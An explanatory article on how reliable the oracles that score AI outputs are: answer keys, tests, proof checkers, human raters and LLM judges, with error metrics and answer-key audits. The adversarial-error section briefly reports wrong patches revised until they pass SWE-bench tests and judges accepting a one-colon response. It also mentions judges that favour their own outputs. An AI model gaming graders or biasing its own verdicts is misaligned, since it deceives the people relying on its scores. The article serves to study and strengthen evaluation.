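# How reliable are the oracles that score AI outputs, and how to test them

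## What an oracle is and how its errors are counted

In software testing and AI evaluation, an oracle is whatever is used to decide whether an output is correct or good. It may be a list of stored answers, a program, a person or another AI model. A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI models, made up of a set of tasks and an oracle that scores the attempts. The published score is a tally of the oracle's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

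Such scores have shaped the field for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a poor result on a 1987 speech benchmark to the funding drought that followed. It also links the revival of neural networks to a 2012 result on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Today benchmark results also inform decisions about whether and how to release a model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

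### The test oracle problem

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. To test a program, an engineer runs it on an input and compares the result with what the program should have produced. The correct result is often hard to know, since people write many programs to compute things they do not already know. Barr, Harman and colleagues call this difficulty the test oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They note that a person has to check the results by hand when no automatic oracle exists.

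The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued in 1980 that testers seldom have a full oracle and get by with partial ones. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay that recounts her argument, gives the example of a tester who doesn't know the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312 but can still reject an answer of 7,000,000. The same tester might well accept an answer of 5, although the true product is about 4.02. The essay therefore describes oracles as heuristics, which help testers make decisions but are sometimes wrong.

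Language models have the same difficulty when they write tests. *Nexus* (2025) prompted GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write test cases from the task descriptions in seven coding benchmarks, then sorted the faulty cases by hand. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 88.89% of the faults were in the expected output and 11.11% in the input. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes overall, but the split fits what testers had long reported about their own work. Scoring AI outputs poses the same problem, because a model can produce a thousand essays or software patches in minutes, and someone or something must then decide which are good.

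### Five kinds of oracle

An answer key is the set of stored answers that a benchmark treats as correct. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, marks a reply correct if its final answer matches the stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published up to 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. A key also needs a matching rule, which can fail even when the key is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that a program that compares strings may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

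An executable test is a program that runs or checks the output and returns pass or fail. For example, a test for a sorting function calls the function on several lists and checks what it returns. A proof checker such as Lean verifies that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules of logic. For example, it either accepts a formal proof that the square root of 2 is irrational or reports the step that fails.

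A human rater reads the output and gives a verdict, for example on whether a comment is toxic. Raters often disagree, so researchers commonly collect three to five ratings per item and take the majority vote as the correct answer (The Decoder, *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*). An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to score the outputs of other models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes two common uses, in which the judge either picks the better of two outputs, such as summaries, or grades a single output against a list of criteria. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used LLM judges for at least part of the scoring and 13.0% used human ratings.

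A language model can act as the oracle itself or write an executable test that serves as one, so the kinds of oracle can overlap. The form of a model-written test may mislead. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) notes that two assertions (lines of code stating what must hold) can have identical syntax even though one encodes a written specification and the other only the model's guess.

### What "ground truth" refers to

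Researchers measure how often an oracle errs by comparing its verdicts with labels they call "ground truth". Barr and colleagues define ground truth as a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. In actual studies, the phrase refers to the source of labels that the researchers have decided not to question.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that they treat human evaluation as ground truth and assume that raters agree or that a fixed protocol settles their disagreements. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines with LLM judges either treat the judge's output as ground truth or apply informal corrections.

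A source used as an oracle can be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the answer key of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, contained dozens of wrong entries. Several sources can also agree and all be wrong. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) checks generated tests against a panel of programs already accepted as correct solutions, and states that the result measures agreement within the panel, because the programs may share a defect. Any error rate for an oracle is therefore relative to some reference.

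### The confusion table

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct. Two judges score them. One is selective and makes some mistakes, while the other accepts every output.

| | Selective judge accepts | Selective judge rejects | Accept-all judge accepts | Accept-all judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 correct outputs | 72 | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| 20 incorrect outputs | 6 | 14 | 20 | 0 |

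A false accept is a bad output that the oracle passes, and a false reject is a good output that it fails. The selective judge makes 6 false accepts and 8 false rejects. The Decoder's article on the broken coding test gives a real example of a false reject, in which the task description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so a program that followed the instructions would fail. Much of the literature uses "false positive" and "false negative" instead. These terms can be confusing because a false accept is a false positive if a good output counts as the positive case, but a false negative if a violation does, as is usually the case for safety classifiers.

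Sensitivity, written q1, is the share of correct outputs that the oracle accepts. Specificity, written q0, is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. For the selective judge, these are 72/80 = 0.90 and 14/20 = 0.70. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it makes no false accepts and complete if it makes no false rejects. They say an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

Youden's J combines the two rates as J = q1 + q0 − 1. It is 1 for a perfect oracle, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for one that does worse than random guessing. The selective judge has J = 0.60. Researchers estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set, a sample of outputs labelled both by the oracle under test and by a more trusted one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) did this for several LLM judges with a random tenth of the data and found that their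 quality varied substantially between settings.

Cohen's kappa starts from raw agreement and subtracts what chance would produce. If P_o is the observed share of agreement and P_e the share expected from how often each party says "correct", then

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

The selective judge agrees with the truth on 86 of the 100 outputs. It accepts 78% of the outputs, and 80% of all outputs are correct, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.78 × 0.80 + 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.668. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or about 0.58.

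The accept-all judge gives every model a score of 100%. It agrees with the truth on 80 of the 100 outputs, so it looks slightly worse than the selective judge if a report gives only agreement. But its specificity is 0, its J is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and its kappa is 0 because chance agreement is also 80%.

An oracle with a low kappa can still be useful. When nearly all items belong to one class, P_e approaches 1 and a few disagreements can lower kappa to zero or below. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of the extraction of legal reasoning, kappa for one rated dimension was −0.11 although the ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found the same effect with an LLM judge that looked for rule-breaking by coding agents. The judge's kappa against human annotators was 0.85 for one type of violation but −0.01 for another that agents rarely committed. Kappa can even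 be lower where raw agreement is higher. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers and got a kappa of 0.42 on a group of cases with 80.8% agreement, but 0.35 on another with 82.3%.

The selective judge, for example, with q1 fixed at 0.90 and q0 at 0.70, has a kappa of 0.60 when 50% of outputs are correct, 0.58 when 80% are and 0.34 when 95% are, while its J stays at 0.60. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends J for choosing between judges, partly because it doesn't depend on the share of correct outputs and partly because the difference a judge measures between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges identically. The paper describes two judges that looked for policy violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations.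 The first judge had higher plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) but missed 36 of the violations, while the second missed 20 and had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

An accuracy ceiling is the highest score or agreement that anyone can reach or recognise, given the errors in the oracle or in the labels used to check it. A flawless model scored by the selective judge would get about 90%, because the judge rejects one correct output in ten. Errors in a calibration set's labels also impose a ceiling. If 5 labels in 100 are wrong, a perfect judge agrees with only 95 of them, and a judge that shares the labels' mistakes appears more accurate. False accepts also limit what repeated sampling can achieve. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work on systems that keep generating code until it passes the tests, where false accepts set a ceiling that more computing cannot raise. In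 the table, 72 of the selective judge's 78 accepted outputs are correct, about 92%, and drawing more outputs from the same model would not raise that share.

### Random, systematic and adversarial errors

Two oracles with the same confusion table can behave very differently, depending on where their errors come from. Random noise is unrelated to any feature of the output except whether it is right or wrong, as when a tired rater occasionally presses the wrong key. If ratings on a ten-point scale are one point too high as often as one point too low, the average over 100 items will typically be off by about a tenth of a point.

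Averaging pass/fail verdicts removes the scatter but can leave a fixed shift in the score. If a judge gets a random 10% of all verdicts wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time will score about 74% over many items. The shift depends only on the judge's error rates and the model's true accuracy, so anyone who knows those rates can correct for it.

Systematic bias follows some feature of the task or the output. Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Adding more items of the same kind repeats such an error. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) shows how convincing the result can look. The study asked LLM judges to choose between a faithful answer and a deliberately wrong one, both written by a model. A length limit set by mistake had cut many of the wrong Turkish answers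 down to a few words. One judge picked the faithful answer in 54% of cases with 50 items and in 64% with 500, compared with 96% in English. The larger sample gave a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 68%.

The gap vanished once Ballı corrected the limit. Replication and a controlled experiment had both seemed to confirm the gap, and only reading the raw answers exposed the fault. Although the fault was in the test items rather than the judge, a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong number in either case.

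Averages such as J also don't show how errors cluster. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which researchers trained models on verdicts with planted errors. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted well how systematic errors affected training.

Adversarial error grows with the attacker's effort. A confusion table counts mistakes on a given set of outputs, whereas an attacker searches for outputs that cause mistakes. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of a false accept, 100 attempts would produce at least one with a probability of 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but more attempts still make a false accept more likely. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, an attacker tried to get software patches known to be wrong past the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It succeeded on 18.4% of sampled tasks with a single attempt and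 on 28.5% when it could keep revising. An exploit, which is an output or action that earns a high score without doing the task, can be very simple. Some LLM judges have approved a response that consisted of a single colon.

The judge that gives a colon a passing grade has no stake in the outcome, and its designers would like to see it fixed. But an oracle can also be biased because it is dishonest, or because whoever runs it gains from a particular result, as when a company grades its own product. Ballı cites research on LLM judges that favour their own outputs, and on distortions from ties between the judge and the model that produced the material. Hostile inputs may never reveal this bias, because the oracle can handle every trick correctly and still favour one party. Finding it requires comparing the oracle with one that has no such interest.

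### Measuring the wrong thing correctly

An oracle can have a sensitivity and specificity of 1 and still support a false conclusion. Bean and colleagues use "construct validity" to mean the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. They separate the phenomenon from the task and the metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the key. An error in the key is an oracle error. If the key is perfect but the problems are a poor sample of mathematical reasoning, the oracle makes no errors, but the score still doesn't support a claim about mathematical reasoning. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score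 would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

The proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but Gupta and Joshi stress that this does not show that the statement expresses the intended problem. The software tester Doug Hoffman made a similar point in 1998 with the example of a program that correctly adds 2 and 2 but takes ten hours, which would pass a test that checks only the sum.

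Whether a verdict counts as an error can depend on what the score is meant to measure. Accepting a correct final answer reached through invalid steps is a true accept on a benchmark meant to measure final answers, but a false accept on one meant to measure reasoning. A larger calibration set can't settle this, because its labels rest on the same definition of "correct" as the score. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) looks for evidence beyond a single benchmark. Scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed presented at least some evidence of construct validity.

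## Choosing an oracle for the task

Short answers with a single correct value are the easiest outputs to score, so a designer first asks whether the task can take that form and what it would lose. If the answers have to stay open-ended, the designer then chooses how to compare them with an answer key, what to show an LLM judge, and which scale to use.

### Posing the task so that a program can score it

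With multiple-choice questions, the oracle only has to compare letters, but the options help the model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on mathematics and engineering questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark, with and without the answer options. OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% with the options and 57.2% without them. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fell from 69.3% to 53.7%. (The paper's text gives 62.9% and 55.6% without options, but those averages include problems from three other sources.) On one algebra problem, Qwen3-235B found the right option by working backwards from the choices. Without them, it made false assumptions and got the answer wrong.

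Part of the drop has other causes. A model can guess among ten options but not among all possible formulas. The open answers also needed a different oracle, o3 prompted to check whether two expressions were equivalent, and any correct answers it rejected would widen the gap. Even so, a multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model can derive an answer by itself.

Keeping questions open but scoring them automatically also means excluding some of them. Aggarwal and colleagues left out proofs, questions with several parts and questions that relied on a missing figure. They later dropped another 128 problems on which the verdicts varied too much. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test of answer-matching methods that excludes proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers with no clear tolerance. Published error rates for answer matching therefore mostly describe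 questions that were easy to mark.

A program can also score outputs longer than a single answer. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,808 workflows in which a model has to call a series of software tools, for example to handle an IT support request. A program compares the model's calls with a stored sequence and gives four scores between 0 and 1, for the choice of tools, their parameters, their order and how much of the request they cover. On 120 hard cases, the program agreed with a human annotator on 92.7% of all scores but only 82.5% of the parameter scores. It penalised extra parameters that the tools allowed and the annotator accepted.

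### Matching a free-form answer to a key

When a model writes its own answer, the oracle has to determine whether that answer means the same as the stored one. A string rule compares the characters. A symbolic rule converts both answers into mathematical expressions and uses algebra software to check whether they are equal. In model-based matching, a language model reads both answers and judges whether they mean the same thing.

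Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give an example that shows the difficulty. The question asks how many crossing points the diagonals of a convex n-sided polygon have inside it, if no three diagonals meet at one point. Each crossing corresponds to a choice of four corners, so the answer is the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, written C(n, 4). It has several equivalent forms:

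C(n, 4) = n! / (4!(n − 4)!) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 = (n⁴ − 6n³ + 11n² − 6n)/24

If the key contains C(n, 4), a string rule rejects the other three forms. A symbolic rule can show that the last two are equal by multiplying out the brackets, but it also has to recognise the notation for C(n, 4), which differs between textbooks. In Huang and colleagues' example, a rule-based matcher rejected the third form. Substituting a number for n is a simple alternative. With n = 6, all four forms give 15, but so does the wrong answer n(n − 1)/2. Testing n = 7 as well exposes the mistake, because the correct forms give 35 and the wrong one gives 21.

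In other cases, whether an answer matches the key depends on the question. An answer of 45° matches π/4 if the question asks for an angle, and "3 hours" matches "180 minutes". Equivalence can also be the wrong test. Liu and colleagues note that if the task is to simplify an expression, an unsimplified answer is wrong even though it equals the key.

To measure how often rule-based matchers fail, Huang and colleagues tested three of them on a strong reasoning model's answers to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference labels. Two people checked a sample of these labels and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.93. At least 99% of the answers that the matchers accepted were correct. Average sensitivity, the share of correct answers that a matcher accepted, was 86% for a matcher that mostly compared strings, and 92% and 93% for two symbolic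 ones. On general science questions, sensitivity was only 35% to 58%.

The matchers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers. A rule-based matcher can therefore understate the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared math-verify, a symbolic matcher, with language models given the question, the key and the answer. The main set contains 2,000 answers, half of which human annotators judged correct. The hard set contains 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, and the last row gives the result of rejecting every answer.

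| Matcher | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Main set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 85.6 | 75.6 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 63.6 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8 | 89.8 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 92.9 | 72.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 91.4 | 95.9 | 87.9 |
| Reject every answer | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.9 |

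The larger language models did far better than math-verify on the main set, especially on multiple-choice questions and text. On the hard set, where 709 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, GPT-4o-mini did barely better than rejecting every answer. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models were more likely to accept wrong answers, whereas rule-based matchers usually err by rejecting correct ones.

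False accepts matter most when the model under test is usually wrong. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), two judges used an answer key to mark 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells. Qwen3-14B accepted 10.3% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.6% of the correct ones. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 17.0% and 7.3%. The judges marked 25.2% and 32.5% of the answers correct, respectively, but their error rates imply a true share of about 20% in both cases. Even Qwen3-14B, the stricter judge, inflated the score, because there were about four wrong answers for every correct one.

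Rules can also accept wrong answers when the answers are matrices, piecewise functions or other complex expressions. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 cases in which math-verify and o3 disagreed, and human annotators sided with o3 in 94% of them. Their reported precision implies that math-verify accepted 93 of these answers, 88 of them wrongly. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't give an overall error rate for either matcher.

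A designer can also combine the methods by applying the rules first and passing only the rejected answers to a language model. Using a small 1.5-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues raised average sensitivity from 93% to 96% this way, and about 98% of the accepted answers were correct. This saves computation but leaves the rules' false accepts uncorrected.

Some outputs can't be judged simply as correct or incorrect. Liu and colleagues added a third verdict, "invalid", for truncated or endlessly repetitive outputs, refusals and faulty questions. Without it, the scores don't distinguish truncated outputs from bad reasoning.

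### What to show an LLM judge

A judge without a reference answer has to solve the problem itself or rely on how convincing the output looks. When Yan and colleagues removed the reference answer from the prompt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the main set fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most other judges lost between 5 and 19 percentage points. The two judges of solar-cell answers also became unreliable without the reference answer.

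Oracles typically err by accepting bad outputs. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a group at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 language models that judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models recognised over 96% of the good feedback but caught less than 25% of the bad, which gives a Youden's J of about 0.2.

Making the judge write its own answer first can reduce false accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), it cut the rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. But the method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. *No Free Labels* (2025) reports that judges without a correct reference agreed closely with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves, and that expert-written references largely fixed this.

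A reference can also omit valid answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) used an LLM judge with a list of accepted answers to mark 624 answers as right or wrong. The judge made 5 false accepts and 66 false rejects, mostly where the list lacked a valid answer. Giving judges retrieved facts helped with such gaps. On 26 answers that the reference labels marked as wrong but annotators considered correct, judges with only the references averaged 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with the facts averaged 0.65 to 0.78.

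Judges don't always follow the reference either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced correct references with wrong ones. Scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge model had learned in training. A judge that departs from the reference may sometimes be right, but its score no longer measures agreement with the reference.

For tasks with many acceptable outputs, the judge may need the source material instead of a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price range per square foot.

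On a benchmark of claims with source documents, giving three judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from 0.57–0.59 to 0.78–0.80. A reference answer helped on questions with a single answer but hurt on news summaries. Giving the judge a correct reference summary along with the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article alone, presumably because the judge treated harmless differences between two good summaries as errors.

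Verma and colleagues found that even a correct reference for a structured task can make a judge worse. Six LLM judges scored the tool calls of five models, once with the stored reference sequence of calls and once without it. The judges graded each of four aspects as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers measured how close each grade came to a program's score. A grade of 0.5 counts as 50% if the program gave 1, so the results are not percentages of correct verdicts. A judge whose grades were unrelated to the output would get about 50%.

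On hard tasks without the stored sequence, the paper reports that all six judges reached 77% to 82%, whatever their size. The full results vary more, from 69–73% on the weakest model's tool calls to 83–85% on Llama-3.3-70B's. But on any one model's tool calls, the judges were within about 4 points of each other, so a larger judge would have gained little. Part of the limit came from the prompt, which told the judges to award 1 by default. A default of 0.5 raised the average by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models, and by at most 1 point for the others.

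Seeing the stored sequence improved some judges' results but lowered GPT-5.4's by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Both tended to penalise calls made in a different order that would have worked equally well. As a control, the researchers showed Gemini a sequence from an unrelated task. On medium and hard tasks, its results were as low with this sequence as with the right one, and 5.7 points lower than with no sequence. The mere presence of a reference seems to have changed how Gemini graded.

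A rubric lists the criteria a judge should apply. When Qwen3-32B judged Llama-3.3-70B with the stored sequence available, a prompt with separate criteria for the four aspects brought its grades 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to the program's than a free-form prompt did. With another judge and a weaker model, the rubric improved results by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but worsened them by 0.8 points on hard ones. Verma and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning with one judge and found that it changed the results by at most 0.3 points.

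Kumar and colleagues also found that stating the requirements removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, more than any other input they tested. A rubric is therefore worth trying, but a designer should compare it with a plain prompt on the hardest cases before adopting it.

### Pass or fail, grades and pairwise choices

Finer grades carry more information than pass or fail, but judges assign them less reliably. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to mark students' short answers to science questions. The model agreed with the human labels on 76% of the answers when there were two labels, and on 57% when there were five. More labels leave more room for disagreement, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The model was also too lenient, and often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct.

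The researchers then ran the judge ten times on each answer and left any answer without a clear majority for people to mark. With two labels, a strict threshold raised accuracy on the remaining answers from 77% to 81% and left 14% for people to mark. With five labels, accuracy rose from 59% to 64%, but people had to mark 46%.

The range of the grading scale can also affect how closely a model's scores match people's. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 12 people and six language models to rate 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The average human and average model scores agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on 0–10. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so the 0–5 scale's better agreement wasn't due to having fewer possible grades. The best scale varied between benchmarks, and each benchmark contributed only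 25 items, so 0–5 is only a reasonable starting point.

Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which also counts a constant difference between raters as disagreement. If people give three outputs 1, 2 and 3 points and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is only 0.33. On benchmarks of open-ended quality, the same model's scores on different scales often didn't match even after the researchers converted them to a common range, so a score out of 5 from one study is hard to compare with a score out of 10 from another.

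A judge can also choose an error category, which a fixed table converts to a score. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tested this on 48 comparisons between rules for selecting answers. When two judge models scored answers on a five-point scale, their systematic error worked against the difference found by human graders in 29 comparisons for one model and 21 for the other. When they only chose an error category, this happened in 4 comparisons for each model.

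A judge making a pairwise choice only has to pick the better of two outputs, not decide what a score of 3 means. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work that found pairwise choices agree with human judgment better than direct scores do. But both outputs may be wrong, so pairwise results can rank models without showing whether any of them is good enough. The choices can also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Li and colleagues cite a test in which leading judges gave inconsistent preferences in roughly a quarter of difficult cases.

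### Costs, errors and first checks

Improving a judge's input may be a better use of a budget than buying a more expensive judge. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, and found that the choice of judge mattered less than the input it was given. Better inputs need not cost much, because the judge needed only the most relevant 11% of the source to find 98% of the errors it found with the whole source. The table compares the main options.

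| Oracle | Cost | Usual direction of error | First check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key with string or symbolic rules | Almost nothing per output; experts must write the key | False rejects of correct answers in another form | Read a sample of the rejected answers |
| Answer key with model-based matching | A short model call per output | Fewer false rejects than rules, but more false accepts | Submit wrong answers that look similar to the key |
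| Executable test | Cheap to run, slow to write well | False accepts if the tests miss a case; false rejects if they demand unstated details | Run solutions known to be correct and solutions known to be faulty |
| Proof checker | Cheap to run; formal statements take expert work | Very few logical errors, but the formal statement may not express the intended problem | Ask an expert to compare the statement with the problem |
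| Human rater | Usually the highest per output | Varies with the rater and the instructions | Have two people rate the same outputs independently |
| LLM judge without a reference | A model call per output | False accepts of plausible outputs | Measure specificity on outputs known to be bad |
| LLM judge making pairwise choices | At least one model call per pair | Inconsistent preferences | Swap the order of the two outputs |

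## Checking an answer key

A matching rule only compares an output with the stored answer. If the stored answer is wrong, the oracle rejects correct outputs and accepts any that repeat the mistake. An audit that looks for such entries has five steps:

1. Flag suspect items, for example those on which several strong models agree on an answer other than the stored one.
2. Ask experts to answer the flagged questions without seeing the key or the models' answers.
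3. Ask them to do the same for a random sample of unflagged items, mixed in so that nobody knows which items have a flag.
4. Correct each wrong entry, or remove the question if it has no single right answer.
5. Re-score every model on the corrected items and report the old and new scores together.

An auditor should use models from several developers to flag items for checking. If the auditor checks only the items that one model failed, the corrections can raise that model's score but never lower it.

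Jin and Zhu (2026) used nearly this procedure in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a system turns a plain English question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The key is a stored query, and an output counts as correct if it returns the same result. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 ran test queries on the databases and wrote a report on each entry. Two researchers independently checked every entry the agent flagged, and the whole team discussed any disagreements. They then searched for the same mistakes elsewhere in each database.

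The team found faults in 263 of 498 entries in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%) and 76 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow (62.8%). For example, one stored query counted pupils from kindergarten upwards, although the question asked about grades 1 to 12. In 78 of the BIRD entries, the question was ambiguous. The agent was right about 83% of the BIRD entries it flagged, and it found 85.7% of the 161 errors that an earlier expert audit reported. However, the team read the agent's explanations before deciding whether an entry was faulty, so wrong but persuasive explanations could have inflated the count. The team also followed known mistakes instead of drawing a random sample, so it could have missed other kinds of fault.

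Relabelling can take several rounds. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel the 50,000 ImageNet images used for scoring, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The team had planned to settle the rules in advance, but new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, so it had to revise the definitions and go back over the images. The annotators also saw model predictions as optional hints, which the team warns may have influenced them. In an earlier test on difficult images, annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's conflicting answer about half the time. If annotators saw the model's answer only after recording their own, they could still use the hint, and their first answer would be independent.

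### Why flags alone give no error rate

Confirmed flags give only a lower bound on the number of errors in an answer key. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, a method flags 100 of them, and experts find that the key is wrong on 60 of these. The error rate is at least 6%, but nobody has checked the other 900 questions. If the experts relabel a random 150 of those and find 6 errors, the estimate for all 900 is 36 errors. The estimated total for the benchmark is then 96 errors, or 9.6%.

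The 95% confidence interval for the unflagged questions is about 13 to 77 errors, so the total is probably between 73 and 137. Even if the sample contained no errors, the upper limit would be about 3/150, or 2%, which is 18 wrong keys. A purely random sample of 250 questions would give a similarly precise estimate, but the experts would find only about 24 wrong keys to correct, compared with 66.

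An auditor who checks only the images that every model gets wrong can miss most of the wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested this method on ImageNet, using new labels from Volkov and colleagues. All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels failed on 1,892 images. Of those with a definite new annotation, 61% had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all images. These figures imply that the 1,892 images included only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

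Hard benchmarks are also often built by choosing questions that models fail, which concentrates answer-key errors in the same way. In Guo's experiments, each halving of the number of images kept multiplied their error rate by about 1.4. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model failed to classify in any of 324 crops. For 32% of those taken from ImageNet, every answer the benchmark accepts is wrong. ImageNet-A also started from model failures, but people then selected clear images of single objects. Its error rate was 10% according to one annotator's labels, no higher than ImageNet's.

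### What agreement between models finds and misses

Many models choosing the same "wrong" option is stronger evidence of an error in the answer key than many models failing the same question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 language models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. All 37 models failed 160 questions, most of which had a correct key. But on seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option.

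Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied this idea to MMLU in a preprint of 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes, they ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer and the key had a different one. The researchers resolved 63 of these cases. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a different option from both the key and the models.

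One question was how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system would affect US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both would fall, but the models answered that net exports would fall and GDP would stay the same. The models were right, because the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

Unanimity still missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already corrected 85 keys among the 5,406 questions, and the 12 models agreed against the original key on only 34 of them. The recall of the method, meaning the share of wrong keys it finds, was therefore 34/85, or 40%. Another 29 of the confirmed errors were new. If they also represent 40% of the errors that MMLU-Redux had not corrected, the total is

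85 + 29/0.4 = 157.5,

or about 158 wrong keys, 2.9% of the questions.

This estimate assumes that unanimity has the same recall for the errors that MMLU-Redux corrected as for other errors. If both methods find mainly the obvious errors, the true total is higher. The estimate also counts the six unresolved keys as correct. If all six were wrong, the total would be about 173. Uncertainty in the 40% recall alone gives a range of roughly 142 to 181. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, but that figure also includes unclear questions and questions with several correct answers.

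Other automatic flags have also missed errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) used the probabilities that models assign to answer options to look for flawed questions in a part of MMLU. It found 22% to 44% of those that experts had identified, though this is only two to four questions out of nine.

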